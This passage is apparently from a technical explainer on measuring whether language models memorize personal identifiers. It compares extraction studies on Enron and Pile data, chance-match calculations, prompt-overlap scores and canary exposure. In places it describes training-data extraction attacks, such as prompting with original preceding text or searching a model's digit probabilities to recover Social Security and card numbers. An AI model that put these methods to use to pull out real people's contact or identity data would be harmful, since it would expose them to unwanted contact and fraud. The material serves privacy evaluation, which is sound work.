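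Larger models leaked more email addresses. The Pythia models give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in size. With the blank header, the number of verified addresses per run rose from 1 at 70 million parameters to 6 at 160 million, 88 at 410 million and 263 at 1.4 billion. GPT-J, the largest model in the study at 6 billion parameters, produced 374. The larger models also invented a smaller share of their addresses. The list contained 0.3% of the email-like strings from the smallest Pythia model, 4.1% of those from the largest and 7.5% of those from GPT-J.

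Repetition in the training data had an even larger effect. In the next table, an identifier counts as recovered if at least one of the 63 runs produced it.

| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
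| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

An address in someone's email signature appears in every message they send and in every reply that quotes one, so it can easily reach the bottom row.

### Why the two studies disagree

Nasr and colleagues found that 86% of the outputs with apparent personal information contained something real, while Makhlouf and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of the strings in their main example were real. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each team collected and what it compared the results with.

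The two studies examined different kinds of output. Nasr and colleagues obtained theirs under conditions that brought out training text, so much of it was copied. Makhlouf and colleagues used prompts that a model can answer adequately by making something up. For example, a model continuing "please send an email to" will nearly always write a string containing an @.

The reference lists also differ. Nasr and colleagues counted a string as real if it appeared anywhere in nine terabytes of text. Makhlouf and colleagues accepted only Enron identifiers, although their models had learned from the whole Pile. If GPT-Neo wrote a real address from elsewhere in the Pile, they counted it as unverified. Subramani and colleagues estimate that email addresses occur about 12.6 million times in the Pile, counting repeats, so the models had many other addresses to copy. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore describe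 their counts as a lower bound.

The two studies also counted different things. Nasr and colleagues counted outputs, and an output with one real address and four invented ones can count as real. Makhlouf and colleagues counted distinct strings, so the same output would score one out of five. Including names and web addresses further raises the share that Nasr and colleagues counted as real.

Neither percentage is much help in judging a single phone number from a chatbot today. Fernando's callers had asked for a pharmacy or a bicycle seller, which is closer to Makhlouf and colleagues' setting, but Gemini Flash is much newer than GPT-Neo. Even within the Enron study, the verified share of email addresses ranged from 0.3% to 7.5% with the same kind of prompt.

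### How many of the Enron phone numbers could be coincidences

The 15 verified phone numbers were in the training data, but GPT-Neo could have generated some of them by chance. Makhlouf and colleagues give no estimate of chance matches alongside these results, but one is easy to calculate with the formula for coincidental matches, n × K / N.

A North American phone number has a three-digit area code, a three-digit exchange and four more digits. Neither the area code nor the exchange can begin with 0 or 1, so there are 800 × 800 × 10,000 = 6.4 billion possible numbers. If the model picked evenly among them, the expected number of matches would be:

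939 × 27,262 / 6,400,000,000 ≈ 0.004

Fifteen matches is almost 4,000 times as many, so uniform guessing cannot be the explanation.

But a model trained on Enron's emails does not have to guess uniformly. A large office often has a whole exchange to itself, so that all its numbers share the first six digits. A model can learn those six digits from thousands of signatures without learning any one number, and then fill in the last four at random. Only 10,000 numbers remain in the candidate space. Assume, for illustration, that 3,000 of the 27,262 listed numbers belong to one exchange. The expected matches then depend on how many of the model's 939 numbers begin with those six digits:

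| Numbers written in that exchange (assumed) | Expected coincidental matches |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 |
| 50 | 15 |
| 200 | 60 |

If only 50 of the 939 numbers, or about 5%, fell in that exchange, chance alone would produce all 15 matches. The totals do not include this count, so the calculation could be wrong by a factor of several thousand.

An evaluator who has the strings can settle this by doing the calculation separately for each exchange and adding up the results:

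expected matches = Σ (nₑ × Kₑ) / 10,000

Here nₑ is the number of strings the model wrote in exchange *e*, and Kₑ is the number of listed phone numbers in that exchange. If the observed matches still far exceed this total, the model must have learned more than the first six digits. Even this estimate is somewhat low, because companies like round numbers, which makes the last four digits not quite random.

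Repetition provides a rough check in the meantime. A model that fills in the last four digits at random is as likely to hit a number it saw once as one it saw fifty times, provided both are in the same exchange. The recovery rate is indeed flat, at about 1.5%, for phone numbers that occur up to five times, and nearly all of those matches could be coincidences. If chance produced matches at the same rate in every row of the table, it would account for about 420 of the 1,091 recovered phone numbers, but only about 22 of the 375 in the bottom row. Memorization therefore remains by far the best explanation for numbers that occur dozens of times. This estimate of chance matches would be too low if the often-repeated numbers were concentrated in the exchanges that the model generates most often.

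For email addresses, a similar flat rate of about 0.3% could come from the naming rule. As Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has learned the pattern first.last@enron.com can produce an address from a name alone.

### Starting from the real identifiers

Subramani and colleagues started from the training data rather than from model outputs. They took 483 real identifiers from the Pile, confirmed by hand, and tested how many each Pythia model could reproduce. They prompted each model with up to 80 tokens of the text that precedes the identifier in the original document and used greedy decoding.

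The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model reproduced 42 of 214 email addresses and 18 of 127 IP addresses, but only 6 of 142 phone numbers.

Among the 61 phone numbers without a country code, the same model got the area code right for 12 and the whole number right for only 2. This is consistent with a model that infers the region from the page and invents the remaining digits. A uniform guess at a complete number would be right once in 6.4 billion tries, so the model had memorized those two unless the preceding text already contained all or most of the number.

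Subramani and colleagues found no link between model size and exact reproduction of phone numbers, whereas Makhlouf and colleagues found that larger models generally produced more of them. But with 61 numbers, each model's rate is based on one, two or three successes, too few to reveal a trend.

### What developers report about their own models

Google can search its own training data and publishes some results, but it tests passages rather than single identifiers. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the procedure. Google takes about a million samples from the training data, gives the model 50 tokens of each, and compares the next 50 tokens the model writes with the original. A passage counts as exactly memorized if all 50 tokens match, and as approximately memorized if they differ by no more than 10%. Google then runs an automatic detector for personal information on the memorized passages.

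The reported amounts have fallen over time. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its first open models of that name, lists some memorized data that the detector rated as personal but none that it rated as sensitive. *Gemma 2* (2024), on the next generation, reports that 0.00026% of memorized data, or about one part in 385,000, contained lower-severity personal information. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) both report that no personal information was observed in memorized outputs. The Gemini result covers the 2.0 and 2.5 models. Google has since released newer models, so these results do not describe the version of Gemini Flash that gave out Fernando's number in 2026.

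When a test finds no personal information in memorized passages, how high the true rate could still be depends on how many passages were checked. With 1,000 passages, for example, it could be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The Gemma 3 report accordingly describes the rate as below its detection thresholds.

The test would also miss many memorized phone numbers. If a model reproduces a memorized number but words the surrounding sentence differently, the passage does not count as memorized and is never passed to the detector. Memorized passages are also often not personal. Many of those that *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found in the training data of a small OLMo model were software licences and other standard text.

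The detector can also make the opposite error, flagging an invented phone number as memorized personal information. A 50-token passage can count as approximately memorized with five tokens (10 per cent) wrong. If each digit is a token, those five could be half the digits of a ten-digit phone number. Google's reports acknowledge that the detector probably overestimates, because it uses broad rules.

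### When the search finds nothing

If an evaluator has the complete training data and a thorough search finds no trace of a number, the model very probably did not recall it. For Gemini and ChatGPT, outsiders can search only public collections that may overlap with the training data, so a number missing from those collections may still be in the training data.

To measure how much a public collection can miss, Nasr and colleagues searched for the text of 494 ChatGPT outputs in their nine-terabyte corpus and by hand on Google. They found 70 in the corpus and 150 on Google. Neither search would find a number that exists only in a business directory the developer had licensed.

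An outsider could search the 2025 crawls for Fernando's number, but the suspected listing dates from before 2021 and may no longer have been online. The Pile is old enough to include the listing, but it has little Spanish text. Not finding the number in either would barely change the odds that the model memorized it rather than invented it.

After training a model on web text, developers also train it on example conversations, human ratings and sometimes users' chats. A search of the web data alone misses identifiers that appear only in this later data. OLMoTrace searches the data from all of OLMo's training stages. The problem hardly arises in the Enron study, because its models had no such later training.

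Subramani and colleagues checked how many of their detections were real, but not how many real identifiers the detector missed. They estimate that American and Canadian phone numbers occur about 307,000 times in the whole Pile, while the repetition counts in Makhlouf and colleagues' Enron study imply that the numbers on the Enron list alone occur at least 208,000 times. One company's email is unlikely to supply two-thirds of all the phone numbers in a collection that includes a lot of web text. Probably either the detector misses many real numbers, or the Enron list contains ten-digit strings that are not phone numbers, in which case some of the verified matches would not be phone numbers either.

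Even a perfect search for the exact string can find nothing when the model did learn it from the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which could still complete up to 40% of the passages.

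The explanation was mostly near-duplicates that the exact filter had missed, which the team found for every passage they looked into. When they removed any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, only about 1% of the passages survived, and these were increasingly predictable sequences, such as counting in Roman numerals.

The experiment used general web text, but the same problem can affect identifiers. A page may put a dot between every pair of digits in a phone number, or spell the number out in words to deter spammers. An exact search for the number in its usual format would miss that page, but a model might well learn the number from it.

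### When the search finds the number

A match in the training data is weaker evidence of recall when the data is larger. Suppose a company's corpus contains 10 million different Spanish mobile numbers, out of the 200 million that begin with 6 or 7. A number that the model picked uniformly at random would have a 5% chance of being in the corpus. If a recalled number is certain to be there, finding Fernando's number would multiply the odds of recall by 20. That is useful evidence, but someone who initially put the odds of recall at 1 to 20 would end up at even odds.

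The page where the number appears can strengthen the case for memorization. Coincidence is much less plausible if the corpus has Fernando's number in an old pharmacy listing than if the number stands alone in a table. How often the number appears also matters. In the Enron data, the models recovered about one in four phone numbers that occurred dozens of times, but only about one in seventy of those that occurred once, and chance may explain much of the lower rate.

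A search match does not establish that the model learned the number from that page. Liu, Blanton and colleagues likewise warn OLMoTrace users not to treat the documents it displays as the cause of the model's output. The model may have learned the number from a copy written differently, or generated it from a rule and happened to be right. A direct test is to remove the page and its near-copies, retrain the model and see whether it still produces the number. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues could do this because their training set had only 33.6 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what OLMo's developers used.

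## Identifiers the prompt gives away

An identifier verified against the training data may have been reconstructed from the prompt rather than memorized. A model can build an email address from a name, or take a fax number from the prompt and change the last digit. Since offices often hold consecutive numbers, the result may be the right phone number, and a search of the training data would find it. Sometimes the model only copies the identifier from the prompt, because a web page prints the same number at the top and the bottom.

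### Three ways of testing

An evaluator can prompt the model with the text that comes just before an identifier in a training document, as Subramani and colleagues did with the Pythia models. This makes recall most likely, because the model sees the same words as in training, but those words may include names, web addresses and other phone numbers that could help it reconstruct the identifier. When the researchers cut the preceding text from 80 tokens to as few as 10, the output became less similar to the real identifier. Either recall or reconstruction could explain this result, since a longer passage is a better reminder and also contains more clues.

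Another method is to prompt the model with a person's name, as in "The email of Nora Field is". The testing program garak uses records of people's names, email addresses and phone numbers, and its documentation describes the probes as tests of whether a model has memorized personal information. A correct address that consists of the person's name and a common provider does not show memorization, because the model could have guessed it from the name in the prompt.

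The evaluator can also ask for any numbers, with a prompt such as "Please list some phone numbers." This prompt gives the model no clues about a particular person's number, but any real number counts as a hit, so coincidental matches are much more likely. Fernando's callers presumably typed nothing that pointed to his number either, so the model is unlikely to have reconstructed it from their prompts.

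### Scoring the overlap

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, proposed a score for how much of an identifier the prompt already contains. They find the longest unbroken run of characters that the prompt *p* and the identifier *s* share, and divide its length by the length of the identifier:

c(s, p) = length of longest common substring of s and p / length of s

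The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores case, spaces and punctuation. For phone numbers, only the digits count. The score for an email address is the average of the scores for the parts before and after the @, weighted by length and leaving out the ending, such as .com.

The made-up address nora.field@example.org has nine letters before the @ and seven in its domain, "example". A prompt that contains "Nora Field" and "www.example.org" covers both parts completely. A prompt that contains only the name covers the first part, but matches no more than one letter in a row of "example". The table also shows a phone number from Britain's range for fiction, once with a fax number one digit away in the prompt and once with an unrelated London number.

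| Identifier | In the prompt | Calculation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nora.field@example.org | Nora Field, www.example.org | (9 + 7) / 16 | 1.00 |
| nora.field@example.org | Nora Field | (9 + 1) / 16 | 0.63 |
| +44 7700 900123 | +44 7700 900122 | 11 / 12 | 0.92 |
| +44 7700 900123 | +44 20 7946 0000 | 2 / 12 | 0.17 |

Luo and colleagues then calculate the hit rate, the share of identifiers that the model gets right, using only the cases whose overlap is below a threshold τ:

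HR(τ) = correct identifiers with c < τ / all identifiers with c < τ

If the model is recalling identifiers, it should still get some right when τ is low. If it is relying on clues in the prompt, its hit rate should fall towards zero.

### Results with the original text

Luo and colleagues tested two versions of mGPT, with 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the smaller mGPT2. All three were trained on mC4, a public collection of web text in about a hundred languages, so the researchers could check what was in the training data. For each of 32 languages, they took up to 2,000 mC4 records, each containing one person's name, email address and phone number. They prompted the models with the 100 tokens before each identifier and used greedy decoding.

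| Model | Identifier | Correct | Hit rate | Average overlap when correct | Average overlap when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 13B | Email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| mGPT 13B | Phone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| mGPT 1.3B | Email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| mGPT 1.3B | Phone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| mGPT2 560M | Email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| mGPT2 560M | Phone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

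When the researchers kept only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rates fell to nearly zero in every language. They read through the correct phone numbers and found that the prompt often contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number or a neighbouring extension. Half of the 13B model's correct phone numbers came from French pages, which had many such near-duplicates.

Luo and colleagues write that correct phone numbers occurred only at high overlap, but their tables for individual languages contain a few exceptions. The 13B model got one English number right at an overlap of 0.20 and one Swedish number at 0.33. The 1.3B model got a Lithuanian number right at 0.00. Unless these numbers are placeholders or appear on thousands of pages, recall is the most likely explanation, and they deserve a closer look than the other 200 or so.

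### Results when asking by name

The researchers also asked for each person's email address in six ways, three of which included the phone number as well as the name. From roughly 290,000 such prompts, the 13B model produced 172 correct addresses (0.06%), 143 of them at Gmail. Across the three models, generic providers such as Gmail accounted for about 80% of the correct addresses. The part before the @ was usually just the person's name. The 13B model got 12 phone numbers right, all in Russian, and each time the digits were part of the email address in the prompt.

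Those prompts were in the language of each record. With English prompts, the 13B model got 307 addresses right, 273 of them at Gmail. Luo and colleagues suspect that the "mail" in "email" made the model more likely to produce "gmail". "Email" also raises the overlap score because it shares four of the five letters of "gmail", but it doesn't indicate which provider the person uses.

The most convincing part of the study is a control for which the researchers collected 16,826 more records and removed any whose email address was in the training data. At each level of overlap, the 13B model got about the same share of these new addresses right as of the addresses it had trained on. A model can't recall an address it never saw, so most of its correct answers for the training addresses probably didn't depend on recall either.

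The model could still have recalled some addresses, even though the hit rates are about the same. With a hit rate near 1% and samples of this size, random variation could hide a difference of about 0.17 percentage points, which is around 85 of the 527 correct addresses in the roughly 49,000 training records.

### The 2,074 phone numbers

For the generic test, Luo and colleagues asked each model for lists of phone numbers or email addresses and drew 20,000 answers per language for each. The phone prompts ended in a country code, such as +1. The 13B model produced 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers that matched real ones in the corpus. It had produced only 118 correct phone numbers when given the original text.

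The researchers call this leakage negligible because the 2,074 matches are only 0.28% of the phone numbers the model generated, which implies a total of about 740,000. But a low match rate does not show whether the model recalled the matching numbers, and the paper does not estimate how many matches would occur by chance.

According to the formula for coincidental matches, n × K / N, a model that invented its numbers uniformly would get 2,074 matches if the corpus contained 0.28% of all possible numbers. For a country with 100 million possible numbers, that means 280,000 different numbers on web pages, which is plausible for a large country but less so for a small one. Far fewer would be enough if the model has learned the common openings. If its numbers and those on the web pages all fall within the same tenth of the range, 28,000 listed numbers would produce as many matches. Chance could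 therefore explain all of the matches or only a small part of them.

An evaluator could narrow this down by keeping the opening of each generated number, replacing the last four digits with random ones and searching the corpus again. If about 2,000 of the altered numbers match, the original matches are what chance would produce. If only 50 match, the model must have learned most of the 2,074 numbers that originally matched, though some may be placeholders. The check needs no further access to the model.

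The model had produced none of the 2,074 numbers in the other two tests. Luo and colleagues take this as further evidence that the earlier hits came from clues and not from stable memories. This evidence is weak because those tests covered only about 50,000 records. A web corpus of this size must contain many more phone numbers, so we should expect little overlap even if the model recalled every match.

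### Whether the result holds for other models

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the risk to privacy. They presented the paper at a leading language-processing conference in July 2026, but it has drawn little published response. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, but the two papers share a lead author.

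The mGPT models are small and old, and may memorize little. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in other models. They took 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers from the web pages in the Pile and gave each model the 200 tokens before each identifier. They repeated the test with the same text translated into four languages. The table shows the number of correct identifiers for three of their seven models.

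| Model | Emails, English | Emails, Spanish | Phones, English | Phones, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 726 (15.5%) | 108 | 495 (16.5%) | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 329 (7.0%) | 187 | 388 (12.9%) | 111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 328 (7.0%) | 227 | 285 (9.5%) | 61 |

GPT-J trained on the Pile. Meta and Alibaba, which developed Llama and Qwen, have not confirmed that theirs did.

Nazare and colleagues do not report an overlap check, so some of these hits may be reconstructions. The translations partly check for this. A translation changes the wording but normally leaves names, web addresses and digits alone, so a model that relied on those clues should do about as well in Spanish. GPT-J's correct phone numbers fell from 495 in English to 21 in Spanish, even though it still wrote a phone number in 1,609 of its 3,000 Spanish answers. GPT-J may be worse at using clues in Spanish, since it learned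 mostly from English text, but that is unlikely to explain a 96% drop. Most of the 495 numbers seem to have depended on the exact English wording, which suggests that GPT-J recalled them.

The hits that survived translation are harder to interpret. Nazare and colleagues argue that the models carry memories from one language to another, but names and digits left unchanged in the translated prompt would produce the same pattern. Llama 3.2 3B kept 89% of its correct Twitter handles in Spanish, 57% of its email addresses and 29% of its phone numbers. We would expect this order if the model were using clues in the prompt, since a handle often repeats a name that already appears there.

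Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Analyzing Entity-level Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could supply a missing field of an Enron email, such as the sender, when given others, such as the date and recipient. They left out prompts that contained the answer. Models that had trained on the Enron emails recovered up to 9.04% of the missing fields with one method of tuning the prompt. OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B, which are similar in size to the largest of those models but were not known to have trained on the emails, recovered at most 0.4%. The prompts gave all the models the same clues, so clues alone cannot explain the difference.

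Luo and colleagues ran their own test of GPT-J on Enron email addresses. The model got 333 addresses (0.95%) right. The average overlap was 0.77 for those addresses and 0.55 for the ones it got wrong, a much narrower gap than for mGPT. Luo and colleagues did not test GPT-J on phone numbers, where Nazare and colleagues' evidence for recall is strongest. The claim that clues explain nearly everything is therefore well supported for mGPT, but not for language models in general.

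### When the overlap score misleads

A model may be recalling an identifier even when it overlaps heavily with the prompt. For example, the model may have memorized a phone number from hundreds of pages, and the prompt may contain a fax number that differs by one digit. Excluding such cases gives a cleaner sample but undercounts recall, so the hit rate at low overlap is closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

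Low overlap does not rule out reconstruction either. If Nora Field's address were field.nora@example.org and the prompt contained only her name, the overlap would be 0.38, even though the model would only need to swap the two names. A name in Cyrillic shares no letters with an address in Latin script, but a model can easily transliterate it. That may explain the one Belarusian email address that mGPT 13B got right at an overlap of 0.00.

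Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, offer a test that does not exclude any cases by overlap. They divide the probability of a string after its original text by its average probability after random passages from the training data:

ratio = P(s | original text) / average of P(s | random text)

A string that is likely everywhere gets a ratio near 1 and does not count as memorized. For the largest OPT and LLaMA models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that count as memorized under the usual definition failed this test. The test should work well for ruling out placeholders such as email@example.com. But it does not solve the problem of clues, because random passages don't contain Nora Field's name. Her address would be likely after the original text and very unlikely after random passages, so it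 would pass as memorized even if the model had built it from her name. A better comparison would keep the name and the website and change everything else.

### Identity numbers

A model can't work out a randomly issued identity number, such as a US Social Security number issued after June 2011, from a person's name, employer or home town. If it gives the right number and the prompt doesn't contain it, the model must have recalled it, retrieved it from elsewhere or guessed it from hundreds of millions of possible numbers. The evaluator still has to check the prompt for partial copies, because forms often print only the last four digits. A prompt that includes those digits cuts the possible numbers from 889 million to about 89,000, yet the overlap is only 4/9, or 0.44, so the case would count as low overlap.

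Other identity numbers encode facts about their holders, as older Social Security numbers and Chinese identity numbers do. A Swedish personal number consists of the birth date, three more digits and a check digit, and the last of the three is odd for men and even for women. A model given the person's birth date and sex can use the check rule to narrow the number to about 500 possibilities.

Italy's tax code, the *codice fiscale*, is the extreme case. It consists of letters from the surname and first name, the birth date, a code for the place of birth, a marker for sex and a check letter. A man named Mario Rossi, born in Rome on 1 January 1980, would have the code RSSMRA80A01H501U. A prompt with those details determines the whole code, except in the rare cases where two people would share one and the tax agency changes some characters. Yet the longest run the code shares with the details is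 two characters, such as the 80 in 1980, so the overlap is only 2/16, or 0.13.

For identity numbers, the evaluator should count how many valid strings remain possible given the prompt and the numbering rules. If only one remains, a correct answer is no evidence of recall. If 500 remain, it is modest evidence, and if hundreds of millions remain, even a single correct answer is very strong evidence.

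### Whether a reconstructed address is a leak

If a chatbot gives someone's address to a stranger, that person may not care whether the model recalled it or worked it out, because the stranger can write to them either way. Legal and policy arguments can miss this. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) argues that regulators should not treat language models as databases of personal information, partly because memorization is rare. Even if it is rare, we can't infer from that how often models reconstruct personal details correctly.

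Reconstruction is worth treating separately because it calls for a different remedy. Removing a page from the training data will not stop a model from combining a name with a naming rule. Luo and colleagues point out that some methods edit a model to make it forget the identifiers it leaked in a test. If the model reconstructed those identifiers, there is no specific memory to remove.

Reconstruction also often gives a stranger little new information. Anyone can guess that Nora Field's email address is her name at Gmail. When mGPT 13B answered such questions, it was right about once in 1,700 attempts, and its answers gave no sign of which were correct. The harm is greater when a model applies a rule the user doesn't know, or finds the name and employer itself and then builds the address.

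Reconstruction should therefore not count as memorization, but it can still expose someone. To measure that exposure, an evaluator needs to compare the model's answers with what a person could work out from the same prompt without the model.

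## Ranking a planted number against its alternatives (canary exposure)

When a model writes a real phone number, clues in the prompt make it hard to tell whether the model recalled the number or worked it out. A developer can avoid this problem by planting a random number, called a canary, in the training data and testing whether the model learned it. The model can't work out a random number from a naming rule, and the developer knows how many copies the training data contains. The usual score for a canary is its exposure, a measure from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018).

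### How the test works

Carlini and colleagues start with a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. They draw the digits at random, add the sentence to the training data one or more times, and train the model as usual. Then they compute the log-probability of the sentence with each possible number and sort the numbers from most to least likely. The canary's position in this list is its rank. Its exposure depends on the rank and on *N*, the size of the candidate space:

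exposure = log₂(N) − log₂(rank)

Nine digits allow one billion numbers, so the highest possible exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000), or 29.9 bits.

| Rank among 1 billion numbers | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

Each extra bit halves the number of guesses that someone working down the model's list would need to reach the canary.

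If the ninth digit is a check digit and the evaluator knows the rule, only 100 million numbers are valid and the maximum exposure falls to 26.6 bits. The evaluator should rank the canary among valid numbers only, because a model that has learned the check rule might rank every valid number above every invalid one. In a list of all one billion numbers, even the least likely valid number would then score 3.3 bits, although the model had memorized nothing.

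An exposure score means little without the size of the candidate space. A perfectly memorized four-digit code scores 13.3 bits, but a nine-digit number with that score has about 100,000 candidates ranked ahead of it.

A high rank also doesn't guarantee the model will write the number. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the canary 281265017 ranked first and was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, 281265117. But the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding from that prompt would have missed the canary. The next eight candidates were all slight variations of it, which suggests a number with one wrong digit can also be a sign of memorization.

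### When there are too many candidates to score

Carlini and colleagues could score all one billion nine-digit numbers because their model was tiny. Even with that model, they estimated that scoring every 16-digit card number would take 4,100 years on one graphics processor.

A cheaper method is to score a random sample of the alternatives and find the share that are at least as likely as the canary:

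exposure ≈ −log₂(share)

If 40 out of a million sampled numbers are at least as likely as the planted one, the share is 1 in 25,000 and the exposure is about 14.6 bits. If none are, the true share is probably below 3 in a million (at 95% confidence), so the exposure is probably at least 18.3 bits, but the sample can't show how much higher it is.

To estimate higher scores, Carlini and colleagues fitted a skew-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve, to the sampled log-probabilities and calculated how much of the curve lay beyond the canary. The curve closely matched the scores of all one billion candidates in their test. But the estimate for a well-memorized canary depends on the far end of the curve, where the sample has few or no numbers, and can exceed the true maximum.

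### The original experiments

Carlini and colleagues added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of financial news. This is the number from the 1938 wallet card. They trained a model with about 600,000 parameters on the text. When they prompted it with "My social security number is 078-", greedy decoding produced the rest of the number. The model had seen only the news and the added sentence, so it could not have learned the number from articles about the card.

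They also tested Smart Compose, Gmail's sentence-completion feature, which Google trained on the emails of millions of users. The canaries were phrases of five or seven random words. They treated the outer four words as known and ranked the one or three middle words against the alternatives. They planted each phrase between 1 and 10,000 times among more than a billion sequences. Phrases that appeared once had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 copies raised it only to 10 bits. That score means only that the phrase ranked in the top thousandth of the list, although Carlini and colleagues describe such a phrase as 1,000 times more likely than a random one.

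Canaries can also show whether a remedy for memorization works. One remedy, differential privacy, limits each record's influence during training and adds noise. When the researchers trained their small model this way, the canary's estimated exposure fell from 31 bits to between 1 and 3.

To check that the results did not depend on artificial secrets, they turned to the Enron emails. They trained a separate model on the messages of each employee who had sent a Social Security number or card number. The estimated exposures of the ten secrets were:

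| Type | Maximum for that many digits | Extracted | Not extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 29.9 | 32 | 10, 13, 13, 16, 22 |
| Card number | 53.2 | 48, 52 | 29, 36 |

The Social Security number's score of 32 is above the possible maximum, so it must come from the fitted curve. To extract the three secrets, the researchers used a search program that read the model's probabilities and followed the most promising digits. An ordinary user typing questions would have found the secrets much harder to extract.

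### Why the score is valid for a planted number

Suppose a developer draws a nine-digit canary, but a software error leaves it out of the training data. The trained model still ranks the billion numbers in some order, perhaps with 123456789 at the top. The developer drew the canary without regard to that order, so it is equally likely to be anywhere in the list. The probability of reaching an exposure of *k* bits by luck is therefore:

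P(exposure ≥ k) = P(rank ≤ N / 2ᵏ) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ

That is about 1 in 1,000 for 10 bits and about 1 in a million for 20 bits. These figures hold even if the model produces some digits more often than others, because the developer drew the planted number at random. The formula for coincidental matches, n × K / N, does not hold in that case.

Half of the canaries that a model has not learned will score at least 1 bit, so a score of 1 or 2 is not evidence of memorization. A developer who plants 1,000 canaries can expect about one to reach 10 bits by chance.

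Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this bound in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Their example is a news site that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. If a model later ranks an article's identifier in the top 1%, the risk of a false accusation is at most 1%. The proof requires that the site drew the identifier uniformly and that the draw had no other influence on the training data.

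Published information often doesn't meet that last condition. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A model that never saw the books would still rank that name above the others, because so many web pages discuss Harry Potter. A clinic's phone number can similarly spread from the clinic's website to several directories. A high rank could then show that the model learned the number, but not that it learned it from the clinic's website.

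### Why it fails for a number the model has just written

The chance bound does not apply to a number found in the model's output, because the evaluator did not draw that number at random. Models mostly generate strings to which they assign high probability, so even an invented number will tend to rank high.

Take again the model that invents Spanish mobile numbers starting with 6 and gives one favourite digit at each of the other eight positions a probability of 0.3. It has memorized none of the 100 million candidates. A number has an exposure of 11 bits or more if at least five of its eight digits are favourites. The chance of such a score depends on who picks the number and how:

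| How the number was picked | Chance of an exposure of at least 11 bits |
|---|---|
| The evaluator draws it at random | 0.04% |
| The model writes it at temperature 1 | 5.8% |
| The model writes it at temperature 0.5 | 65% |
| The model writes it with greedy decoding | 100% |

With greedy decoding the number has rank 1 and the maximum exposure of 26.6 bits, exactly as if the model had memorized it perfectly.

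The same thing happens with obvious patterns. The Social Security number 123-45-6789 will rank near the top in almost any model trained on English text, because its digits are in counting order and sample forms use it. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that continues the prompt "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" has not revealed anyone's data.

Google could compute the rank of Fernando's number after a question about a pharmacy. The number would probably rank very high, since Gemini Flash wrote it for several people, but it would do so whether the model recalled it or invented it. A low rank would be more informative. If the number ranked 40 millionth out of 100 million in a model without a search tool, the model probably had not memorized it, at least not in connection with that question.

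### What a reference model adds

A reference model shows how likely the number would be without the record in question. Ideally, the developer trains it in the same way and on the same data, leaving out only that record. Suppose the model under test ranks a phone number first out of 100 million. If the reference model ranks it fifth, the general pattern of the data explains most of the score. If the reference model ranks it 30 millionth, the number's exposure is 26.6 bits in the model under test but only 1.7 bits in the reference model, and the record is a much better explanation than the general pattern.

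The comparison with a reference model is still biased if the evaluator takes the numbers from the tested model's output. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points will assign somewhat different probabilities to the same number, and each tends to write numbers that it rates as more probable than the other does. The evaluator can measure this effect by having the reference model write numbers too, then checking how much more probable it rates them than the tested model does. If equally large gaps appear there, the original gap is no evidence of memorization. Several membership inference tests rely on a reference model, but outsiders do not have one for Gemini or ChatGPT.

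### Real identifiers that are already random

Some identifiers in ordinary training data are random, so they can serve as canaries without being planted. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use cryptocurrency wallet addresses and hashes, which are fixed-length strings computed from files and other data. For each real string in the dataset they want to check, they generate 127 others by the same rules and see how the model ranks the real one.

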